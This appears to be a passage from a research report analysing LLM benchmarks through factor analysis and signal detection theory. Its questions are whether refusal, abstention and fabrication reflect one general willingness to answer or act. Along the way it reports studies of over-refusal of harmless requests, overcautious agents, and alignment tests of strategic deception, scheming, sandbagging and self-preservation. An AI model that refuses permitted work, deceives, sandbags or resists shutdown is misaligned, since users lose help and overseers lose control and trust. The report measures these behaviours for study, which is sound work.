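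The refusal factor is bipolar. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with scores on OR-Bench-Hard at −0.67 to −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. These correlations are negative only because a refusal counts as a success on HarmBench and a failure on OR-Bench-Hard.

Readiness to refuse raises both warranted and unwarranted refusals, and the answer-propensity hypothesis predicts that readiness to answer likewise raises both right and wrong answers on factual tests. If evaluators reversed the fabrication rate so that high scores were good, answer propensity would also look bipolar. The refusal factor is thus an example of one response tendency affecting two scores, although it comes from responses to harmful and harmless requests rather than factual questions.

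The near-zero correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness (0.01) should be interpreted cautiously, because only two benchmarks define the refusal factor and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, tests refusal of harmful requests. Individual tests can also be correlated when the factors are not. Scores on AHB, which belongs to the refusal factor, correlate at −0.56 with those on TruthfulQA.

Contextual harm is less separate, correlating at 0.65 with refusal strictness. It differs from refusal strictness in that its two benchmarks don't share the trade-off with over-refusal.

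Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their results by fitting models to the individual prompts. Even a one-dimensional model gave loadings of +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard, so the bipolar pattern doesn't depend on having three factors. The number of factors is less certain. One criterion in the prompt-level analysis supported two dimensions, as did one of the two tests based on comparison with random data, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the safe conclusion.

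The three factors also divide the benchmarks by type of grader. Language models graded all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, while text matching graded both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor. This may be a coincidence, but text matching can miss a refusal in unusual words, so grading could account for some of the separation between factors. Grading is less likely to explain the negative correlation within the refusal factor. A grader that counted too many responses as refusals would raise HarmBench scores and lower OR-Bench-Hard scores, but it would produce a correlation only if it made this error more often for some models than others.

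*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) also reports a strong link between safety and over-refusal, in tests of 24 models on newly generated prompts. Refusal didn't always increase with capability. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score for refusing new harmful prompts fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter one.

Refusals of different kinds of harmful prompts are also correlated. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a factor analysis of refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, in which the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the next. It interprets this as a shared mechanism for refusing all kinds of harm. But a set with only harmful prompts cannot distinguish a model that recognizes harm well from one that refuses often in general, since both get high scores.

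### A general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios cover 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human oversight and correction) and scheming.

Many of the scenarios put a model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help with the financial projections for a subscription business that spends $150 to win a customer who will pay about $60 in total. If the model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber lost money for years, and then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. A good response keeps objecting and does not help polish the figures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5.

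Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviors, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests. Its highest loading is 0.96, for strategic deception. Its loadings are low for behaviors on which nearly every model scored well, such as not underperforming on purpose (0.23).

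The general alignment factor overlaps with capability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, was 0.72 across the 19 models with a score on the index. Capability would then account for about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be from 16% to 78%.

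Caution may account for some of the rest. Declining to help is part of a good response in many scenarios, including the one about the subscription business, so a generally reluctant model could score higher on many behaviors. The 37 behaviors include no separate test of over-refusal that would offset those gains. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because the scoring guide reserves the top mark for responses that are also helpful. Refusing to produce harmful content also has a loading of 0.66, well below the 0.89 for not exploiting users' emotions, which has little to do with refusing.

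Self-preservation is the only behavior with a negative loading, at −0.11. Models score higher on it for showing less self-preservation, for example by supporting keeping a switch that can shut them down. The negative loading therefore means that models with better scores elsewhere showed slightly more self-preservation, although Petrova and Burden interpret it as less self-preservation among better-aligned models. The 95% interval for a correlation of this size among 24 models is about −0.49 to 0.30, so there may be no relationship.

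### Why the studies found different numbers of factors

The choice of tests is probably the main reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can separate strict refusal from good judgment because they include OR-Bench-Hard, where strictness lowers the score while raising scores on the other tests. Petrova and Burden have no such test, so caution and good judgment can both raise their scores. Honesty and manipulation also make up 16 of their 37 behaviors, and a component that captures as much variation as possible will mostly reflect whatever the suite covers most heavily.

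Deniz and colleagues show how much the mix of tests can matter. They ranked models by their average scores on nine existing safety tests and by their scores on newly generated harmful prompts. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of −0.016 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Seven of the nine tests measured refusal, and the other two checked whether a model's output contained harmful language. When the researchers averaged only the refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670.

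Scoring direction has a narrower effect. Reversing a score changes the sign of its loading, but not the number of factors or the variation they explain. It can, however, distort an average. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18 as originally scored and +0.78 after OR-Bench-Hard is reversed, so a plain average of the original scores cancels much of what the three have in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce models' ranking on the three-benchmark average from 25 well-chosen prompts. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79 with the original scoring and 0.96 with OR-Bench-Hard reversed.

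A single judge can also make separate behaviors look related. A model's general manner may raise all the scores Claude Opus 4.5 gives it. If the 37 behaviors were unrelated and only this effect connected their scores, its variance across models would have to be about 1.2 times that of the behaviors themselves (0.54/0.46) to produce an average correlation of 0.54. An effect that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still strengthen the factor.

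Petrova and Burden's checks of the judge do not rule this out. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human scores on 50 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with it fairly well on a larger set, at 0.77 and 0.72. It also showed almost no favoritism toward other Claude models. However, the judge and the human raters seldom picked the same faults in a response (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is full agreement), even when their overall scores were similar. This would be expected if overall impressions influenced both the judge and the raters, though Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria may be responsible.

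The small number of models is another weakness. With 24 models and 37 behaviors, Petrova and Burden could not run the standard check of whether a sample is adequate for factor analysis. The comparison with random data makes it unlikely that the first component is due to chance, but individual loadings are uncertain and a smaller second factor would be easy to miss.

Many of the models are also closely related. The three Claude models rank first, second and fourth for overall alignment, and the three Mistral models rank last. By the author's calculation from the published scores, differences between developers account for about 85% of the variation in overall alignment, compared with an average of 35% expected from random grouping. The effective sample is therefore closer to nine developers than to 24 independent models. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the general factor could arise because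 developers train for many good behaviors at once. In that case, a developer that puts more work into alignment would score higher on all of them, even if the behaviors had no common cause inside a model.

The sample in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is larger but has a similar problem. Seven developers supplied 122 of the 192 models, including 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. The list includes GPT-4o mini and a dated release of it, which may be the same model. The refusal factor could still be real even though many models are related, since a developer's refusal policy does affect how its models behave. But if each developer applies one policy to most of its models, there are far fewer than 134 independent policies.

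### When a response habit looks like a trait

Scores can also vary together because of a response habit that affects models' answers regardless of what a test is meant to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff looked for such habits in 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). They used 29 scales and tasks from research on human personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

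Their method relies on pairs of opposites. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item, because agreement indicates the trait, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. A neurotic person should agree about worrying and disagree about keeping cool. Someone in the habit of agreeing will agree with both. If x is the response to an item and m the midpoint of the scale, then

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

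Here θ is the trait, b is the habit, and e is noise. The sign k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, so the trait moves the two kinds of response in opposite directions and the habit moves them in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation, across respondents, between average responses to forward and reverse items. If trait and habit are independent and noise is negligible, the habit accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

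| | Humans (20,993) | Language models (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reverse items, across five traits | −0.82 to −0.69 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of variation due to response habit | 9% to 16% | 81% to 90% |

Five models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations for language models are +0.55 to +0.74, which still implies a share of about 78% to 87%.

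The habit can make a test look very reliable. On scales with few or no reverse items, language models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently items measure the same thing, between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, their answers had almost no consistency. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of models' answers, compared with −0.41 for humans. The effect also appeared in choice tasks, where a model might favor the option labeled "B" whether or not it was the riskier one.

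These findings suggest interpreting with care the alpha of 0.978 that Petrova and Burden report for their 37 behaviors, all scored in the same direction. A tendency to choose high numbers can't explain their result, because a judge scored the models' replies to realistic scenarios. But a general habit of caution could also produce a high alpha if most of the scenarios reward it.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for refusals, with harmful requests acting like forward items and harmless lookalikes like reverse items. A model that can tell them apart refuses only the harmful requests, while a strict model refuses both. When the scores are expressed as refusals, the correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the two harm benchmarks become +0.67 to +0.77. By the author's calculation, strictness would account for 84% to 89% of the variation between models, and the ability to tell the two kinds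 of request apart for 11% to 16%. This assumes that the two traits are independent and affect both kinds of request equally, which is probably not exactly true.

Answer propensity is a response habit, which personality researchers treat as an error to remove. The results of Meyer and colleagues make it more plausible that such habits cause large differences between models. However, they found that a model's habit was most stable within a questionnaire or type of test and less stable between self-reports and tasks. Similarly, a willingness to answer short trivia questions might not carry over to longer writing. The habit was also weaker in commercial models, averaging 0.23 in size compared with 0.48 in open-weight models, so it may matter less among the most capable systems.

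### Closer evidence from factual questions

No published factor analysis appears to combine attempt rates, accuracy and fabrication rates from several factual tests. The closest is *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026). Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions and separately tested whether their answers were correct. One of the six benchmarks was SQuAD, whose questions normally come with a Wikipedia passage. Moran and Whiting removed the passages, making it a test of general knowledge.

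Their analysis measures how much models agree on which questions are easy. It treats each "yes" as a sign that the model's hidden confidence has passed a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden confidences of each pair of models. Suppose one model says yes to 90% of questions and another says yes to 60%, all of which are among the first model's 90%. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41, but the estimated correlation between their hidden confidences is 1, because the models order the questions by difficulty in the same way and differ only in their thresholds.

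On SQuAD, a single factor explained about 55% of the variation in models' judgments. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks, models tend to agree on which questions are hard and differ mainly in their thresholds for answering. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and on a set of legal tasks, and it did not hold in mathematics. The shared factor is not answer propensity, because it describes questions rather than models, and differences in answer propensity appear in the thresholds.

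Those thresholds were fairly consistent. Moran and Whiting compared how often each model said yes across five sets of judgments, and the median correlation between sets was about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. A model's overall confidence was only weakly related to its overall accuracy, so capability doesn't simply determine how often a model says yes. The evidence for carryover between tests is weaker than it appears, because the five sets come from only two benchmarks, SQuAD and a mathematics test, and some of the correlations are between different confidence questions on the same benchmark.

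The shared sense of difficulty also only partly predicted which questions models got right. Across all SQuAD questions, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar factor for actual performance. On questions where models differed substantially in both confidence and success, the correlation was only 0.23. Models with different thresholds would then differ more in how many of these questions they attempted than in how well they chose which to attempt. However, a model that says it can answer a question may not actually answer it, and Moran and Whiting did not analyze fabrication rates.

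Two tests of abstention add some indirect evidence. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist. Hallucination rates among its six main models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined more of these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, as we would expect if models differed in their general willingness to answer. Llama 3.1 8B was also the most cautious of the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested on Wikipedia questions.

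*AbstentionBench* (2025) measures how often models decline questions they should decline, such as unanswerable ones. Several models with nearly equal accuracy differed widely on this measure. The open reasoning model s1.1 32B had an average accuracy of 0.80 and declined 43% of these questions, whereas a version of Llama 3.1 70B had an accuracy of 0.79 and declined 67%. The relationship between accuracy and abstention also varied a lot between datasets. These results are a poor basis for a factor analysis of answer propensity because models rarely declined questions they should have answered on most of the datasets, so greater willingness to answer could have increased accuracy only slightly.

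### An analysis that would test the hypothesis

A direct study would use at least four factual tests with different question sources and graders. Each test would record right, wrong and declined answers separately, and every model would get the same neutral instructions and no web access. The factor analysis would include each test's accuracy and fabrication rate, but not its abstention rate.

The analyst would need two more measures to decide how to rotate the axes. Accuracy on a separate set of questions that models must answer would load only on a knowledge factor, and the attempt rate on unanswerable questions would load only on an answer-propensity factor.

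The ten scores have 45 pairwise correlations. The model would estimate 18 loadings, one correlation between the factors, and four terms linking accuracy and fabrication within the same test. That leaves 22 degrees of freedom for testing whether the model fits.

The three main explanations predict different results among models with equal knowledge.

| Comparison at equal knowledge | General capability only | General answer propensity | Product of the individual tests |
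|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rates on different tests | Little or no correlation | Clearly positive | Little or no correlation |
| Accuracy on one test and fabrication on another | None or negative | Positive, but perhaps weak on hard tests | Little or no correlation |
| Attempt rate on unanswerable questions and fabrication on other tests | Little or no correlation | Positive | Little or no correlation |

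If fabrication rates on different tests correlated strongly with each other but not with accuracy, the results would support only half of the hypothesis. Models would differ in how readily they give wrong answers, but the more willing models would not give more right ones.

The sample should include many developers and only a few models from each. With 134 independent models, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.36, so a sample of that size is barely large enough to detect a weak link between accuracy and fabrication. With 24 models, the interval is about −0.22 to 0.56. The analyst should also fit the factor model repeatedly, leaving out one developer each time, and check how well it predicts that developer's scores. Those predictions should be poor if the factor reflects only a few companies' policies.

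## Signal-detection studies: willingness against discernment

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures separately how well people can distinguish two kinds of case and how willing they are to respond. In a typical experiment, a person listens for a faint tone that is present on only some trials. Saying "yes" when there is a tone is a hit, and saying "yes" when there is none is a false alarm. People who say "yes" more readily have more hits and more false alarms, much as a model that answers more readily gives more right and more wrong answers.

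The theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of evidence and that the person responds when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The amounts form one bell curve when the signal is present and another when it is absent. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate and the curves are equally wide, then

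d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of zero means the person can't tell the cases apart. A positive c means the person responds only when the evidence is stronger than the midpoint.

For factual questions, the criterion corresponds to the confidence threshold described earlier. The signal cases are the questions a model would get right if it had to answer, and answering is the positive response. If K is the share of such questions, accuracy is K·H and the fabrication rate is (1 − K)·FA. The table shows three hypothetical models with K = 50%.

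| | Bold model | Cautious model | More discerning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d' | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Criterion c | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 89% | 60% | 89% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 11% | 11% |
| Right, of all questions | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The bold and cautious models each make the right choice about whether to answer on 75% of questions, so a single score for good decisions would rate them the same, even though the bold model should answer less and the cautious one more. The third model gets as many right answers as the bold one and as few wrong answers as the cautious one. No change of criterion could produce this result in either of the other two.

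### Which response counts as positive

Most signal-detection studies of language models concern actions and refusals, not factual answers. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to carry out a task. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' judgments of whether an action is worth taking. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) examines refusals of harmful requests. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests models' judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These studies count different responses as positive, so the sign of the criterion c means something different in each.

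| Study | Signal cases | Positive response | A positive c means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks the agent should not carry out | Abstaining | Leaning toward acting |
| Dong and colleagues | Situations that call for action | Acting | Leaning against acting |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Unsafe requests | Refusing | Leaning against refusing |
| Laubrock | Texts written by an AI | Answering "AI" | Leaning toward "human" |

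### Seventeen agents and 263 pairs of tasks

Liu and colleagues gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. In one task where the agent should not act, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy document. The file's metadata lists the version as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025.

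The researchers compared two explanations of the results. If models differ only in their propensity to act, they should all have the same d', meaning they tell the two kinds of task apart equally well. If discernment is a separate ability, d' should also vary between models.

Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 95% intervals for these two models do not overlap. Liu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the second account. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73) but very different criteria (0.47 and 0.01). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash performed almost equally well on tasks they should carry out, but 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly holding back was about 21 percentage points higher.

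Liu and colleagues are right to reject the single-propensity account, but propensity is still the larger source of differences in how often models abstain. The criterion (c) ranged from 0.01 for Opus 4.7 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash, so every model leaned at least slightly toward acting. By this report's calculation from the published values, d' and c are uncorrelated across the 17 models (−0.01). Since z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c, a change in c has twice the effect on each z-transformed rate as an equal change in d'. On this scale, criterion accounts for about 78% of the variation in how often models abstain, both when they should and when they shouldn't, and the two rates correlate at about +0.57.

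The criterion also differs by provider.

| Provider | Models | Mean d' | Mean c | Range of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Open-weight models | 6 | 1.32 | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.76 |
| Google | 2 | 1.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.85 |

Liu and colleagues call the criterion (c) the clearest difference between providers, but the evidence for this is modest. The four provider groups account for about 55% of the variation in c and about 45% of the variation in d', compared with 19% expected from random grouping. OpenAI's models alone span more than half of the full range of c.

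DeepSeek's models are a clearer example of a change in willingness. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d' hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 (95% interval for the rise: 0.14 to 0.41). The newer model completed more of the tasks it should have done (87% against 82%) and correctly held back from fewer of the others (43% against 52%). Liu and colleagues say they would expect this from training that rewards action, though they have no direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model.

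The measured criterion also depends partly on the software that connects a model to its tools. When Liu and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 with different software, it correctly held back 13 points more often and completed the tasks it should have done about 7 points less often. They also changed the service that hosted the model, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

### Moving the criterion in tool-use decisions

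A criterion calculated from hits and false alarms depends on how hard a test's cases are, which makes it difficult to compare across tests. Dong and colleagues tried to solve this with 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool, each with a calculated evidence score. The score is how much closer the tool would bring a situation to its goal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is the distance from the goal and m is the change the tool makes. In a room two steps too dry (v = −2), a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero. The researchers then fitted each model's rate of "yes" answers to a curve:

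P(yes) = L(a(ΔU − τ))

L is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. Its slope, a, measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion.

The study covered 44 open models. Of the 21 with a well-measured criterion and their reasoning mode off, 18 were too reluctant to say "yes". Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Part of the reluctance was a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. The preference for "no" explained nearly all the apparent caution of four models, but the other 12 were still cautious after accounting for it.

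The curve is an approximation. Models responded to whether a tool would help but hardly at all to how much it would help, and they accepted tools that would make no difference about as often as helpful ones. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is extrapolated for those models. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign of τ and the order of the models rather than on exact values.

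They also tried to change the criterion without changing sensitivity. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished its "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and pushed the activity in that direction. They then trained an unmodified copy of each model to imitate the modified one. The table shows the results on questions left out of training.

| Model | Criterion τ, before and after | Sensitivity a, before and after | Correct decisions, before and after |
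|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33, −2.11 | 0.47, 0.55 | 60%, 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88, +0.86 | 0.75, 0.73 | 65%, 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17, +0.30 | 0.36, 0.35 | 59%, 61% |
| Mistral-24B | above +3, +0.19 | 0.59, 0.42 | 59%, 62% |

All four models became more willing to act, and none showed a statistically significant change in sensitivity, but the researchers could rule out a change larger than 0.12 only for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b. Mistral-24B's sensitivity fell by 0.17, which may be a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm.

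The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, including tests of whether to call a tool or ask for missing information. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark, the model became more willing to act or to say "yes". Some of this was a preference for the word "yes", but on the two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, both models tested shifted more than such a preference could explain. Decisions generally improved where a model was initially too cautious, and stayed about the same or got worse where it was too bold.

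Differences in criterion between unmodified models carried over poorly to other tests. Across 18 models, the criterion on the new questions barely correlated with the criterion on three of four other benchmarks, including −0.01 on one test of tool use. The fourth correlation was 0.51, but it depended on three models. Sensitivity on the new questions was related to sensitivity on three of the four benchmarks. The weak criterion correlations count against a general propensity, though not decisively, because with 18 models the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.01 runs from about −0.47 to 0.46. The same intervention can thus shift decisions on many tests even if models' usual criteria differ from one test to another.

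### System prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts, the background instructions a model receives before a user's request. The eight families of prompts had different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague reminder to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. They tested ten open-weight models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest. To save money, they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

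| Share of otherwise unexplained variation due to | Criterion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 29% | 8% |
| Prompt clarity | 19% | 1% |
| Which model it was | 94% | 91% |

These percentages are partial eta-squared values, which compare each effect with the variation left over after accounting for the others, so they don't add up to 100%. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55). Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily, with c falling from 0.51 to 0.36, but had no statistically significant effect on sensitivity (d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41).

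The change in behavior was moderate. By the author's calculation, with d' fixed at 2.37, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Both rates rise, as the bipolar refusal factor would suggest. Sensitivity also varied somewhat, from 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering to 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence.

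The main result held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests. Prompt family then accounted for 21% of the remaining variation in criterion and 6% in sensitivity. A larger concern is that the study counted only outright refusals as positive responses. A model that replied to a dangerous request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative was scored as having missed the danger. Clarifying questions alone made up about a third of all responses. The d' values therefore measure how well refusals separate safe requests from unsafe ones, and a model may recognize danger better than its d' suggests.

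### Whether sensitivity stays the same when bias changes

Signal detection theory assumes that a change in willingness does not affect discernment. If that assumption is wrong, an analyst could mistake a change in willingness for a change in discernment.

Laubrock tested this assumption with six open base models and their post-trained versions (post-training turns a base model into an assistant). The prompts stated that an AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. Changing this share should affect a model's readiness to answer "AI" but not its ability to tell the texts apart. Raising it from 20% to 80% moved c by an average of 1.19. Across the 72 comparisons, d' changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, and in 28 of them the 95% interval for the change excluded zero.

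More of the 72 intervals excluded zero than the four or so expected if sensitivity had been perfectly stable. Sensitivity was therefore not strictly constant, but treating it as constant is a reasonable approximation because the criterion moved more than eight times as far. In many comparisons, the model gave nearly the same answer to every text, which makes the criterion (c) hard to measure. Of the 14 comparisons without this problem, all showed a clear shift in the criterion and only three showed a clear shift in sensitivity.

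Laubrock calculated d' from how a model ranked the texts by its relative preference for the answer "AI". A change in willingness that affected every text equally would not change that ranking or d'. The prompts must therefore have affected some texts more than others. The models were also poor at the task, often no better than chance, so a change of 0.14 is large relative to their sensitivity.

The other studies calculate d' from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which adds another source of error because the formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the evidence for right answers to factual questions was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. The ratio of the wrong-answer width to the right-answer width, estimated from the slope of a plot of z(H) against z(FA), was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and mostly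 between 0.5 and 0.65 for the two instruction-tuned models. With a ratio of 0.6, a model that only became more willing to answer might go from 59% hits and 10% false alarms to 80% and 40%. Under the standard formula, its d' would fall from 1.51 to 1.10, although its discernment had not changed.

In another test, Liu and colleagues added one of two instructions to agents' system prompts. The mild instruction was a single sentence allowing the agent to decline or ask a question. The strong one listed specific checks to make before acting.

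| Model | c with no, mild and strong instruction | d' with no, mild and strong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85, 0.42, 0.24 | 1.49, 1.72, 1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76, 0.38, 0.40 | 1.32, 1.35, 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01, −0.34, −0.65 | 1.73, 1.79, 1.77 |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.7, the mild instruction changed almost nothing but willingness. The strong one also raised sensitivity in two of the three models, probably because its checks specified what to look for. Opus 4.7's willingness was already close to neutral, so extra caution made its results worse overall. Under the strong instruction, the share of pairs in which it handled both tasks correctly fell from 59% to 51%.

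### Carrying the results over to factual answers

The distinction between willingness and discernment applies to factual questions, but the numbers from these studies do not transfer directly. The right decision about whether to cancel a flight is the same for every model, whereas whether a model should answer a factual question depends on what that model knows. An evaluator therefore has to make each model answer every question to find out which ones are signal cases for it, and that set changes when the model learns new facts.

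Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA questions with and without the option to decline, which allows a rough calculation of its sensitivity (d') and criterion (c). If GPT-4o kept the answers it gave without that option, it attempted 47% of the questions it would have got right and 37% of those it would have got wrong. With answering as the positive response, d' is about 0.26 and c about +0.20. GPT-4o's sensitivity on the agent tasks was 0.99, the lowest of the 17 models but much higher than its sensitivity on SimpleQA. Some of the gap comes from the four-option format of the SimpleQA test, since a model will guess correctly on some questions it has no reason to attempt.

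Evidence that bias and sensitivity move separately is weaker for factual answers. Cacioli tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions, using the average probability of the words in each answer as the evidence. Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version had similar sensitivity but different criteria, so instruction tuning seemed to affect mainly willingness. However, a system prompt encouraging caution changed the criterion, c, by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both. Cacioli's criterion describes confidence in answers the models had already given, not decisions to decline, so these results are only indirect evidence about abstention.

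Meta-d' compares a model's performance on a task with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) notes that the measure requires a task with two possible answers, so it is not well defined for open-ended questions.

Abstention on factual questions may not follow a fixed evidence cutoff. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models treated up to 40% of questions inconsistently, declining them at one threshold and answering them at a higher one. Wording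 can evidently change a model's willingness to answer a great deal, even when the model doesn't compare a stable level of confidence with a cutoff.

A model's willingness to act may also be a poor predictor of its willingness to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku attempted far fewer AA-Omniscience questions than GPT-5. On Liu and colleagues' agent tasks, however, Haiku leaned more toward acting than GPT-5, with a c of 0.29 against 0.04 and 95% intervals that do not overlap. Haiku's low attempt rate may partly reflect a lack of knowledge, and the GPT-5 settings may have differed between the tests. Still, a strong general propensity should have made GPT-5 more willing to act than Haiku.

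## Experiments that change how often one model answers

Experiments on a single model largely avoid the differences in knowledge that complicate comparisons between models. Researchers can make the model answer more or less often and count the right and wrong answers it gains or loses. Changing the prompt, the length of the model's reasoning or its internal activity does not change its stored knowledge, but further training might.

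### Asking the same questions twice

To calculate their Refusal Index, Pan and colleagues need to know how a model would have answered the questions it declined, so they test each model in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, they repeat only the questions it declined, with a prompt that requires an answer. They then know whether the model declined each question and whether its answer, free or forced, was wrong.

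The index correlates the chance of declining a question with the chance of getting it wrong, but each pass gives only a yes-or-no outcome. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the correlation with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how two hidden quantities vary together.

1. Give each question two hidden scores, one for how strongly the model leans toward declining it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. Assume that the two scores, suitably rescaled, follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ.
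2. Choose a cutoff on each score that matches the observed totals. If the model declined half the questions, the first cutoff is at the middle of the curve.
3. Count the questions in each of the four combinations (declined or answered, right or wrong), and find the value of ρ that makes those counts most likely.
4. Convert ρ into a rank correlation, which is the Refusal Index: (6/π)·arcsin(ρ/2).

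Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 right if it had to answer them all. If it declined at random, it would have missed about 25 of the 50 it declined. If it would have missed 35 of them, ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. An index of 0 means that refusals are unrelated to errors, and 1 means that the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to miss.

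The same value of ρ predicts how this model would score if it declined more or fewer questions with equal skill.

| Declined | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 33% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |

As in the confidence-threshold model, accuracy and the fabrication rate rise together.

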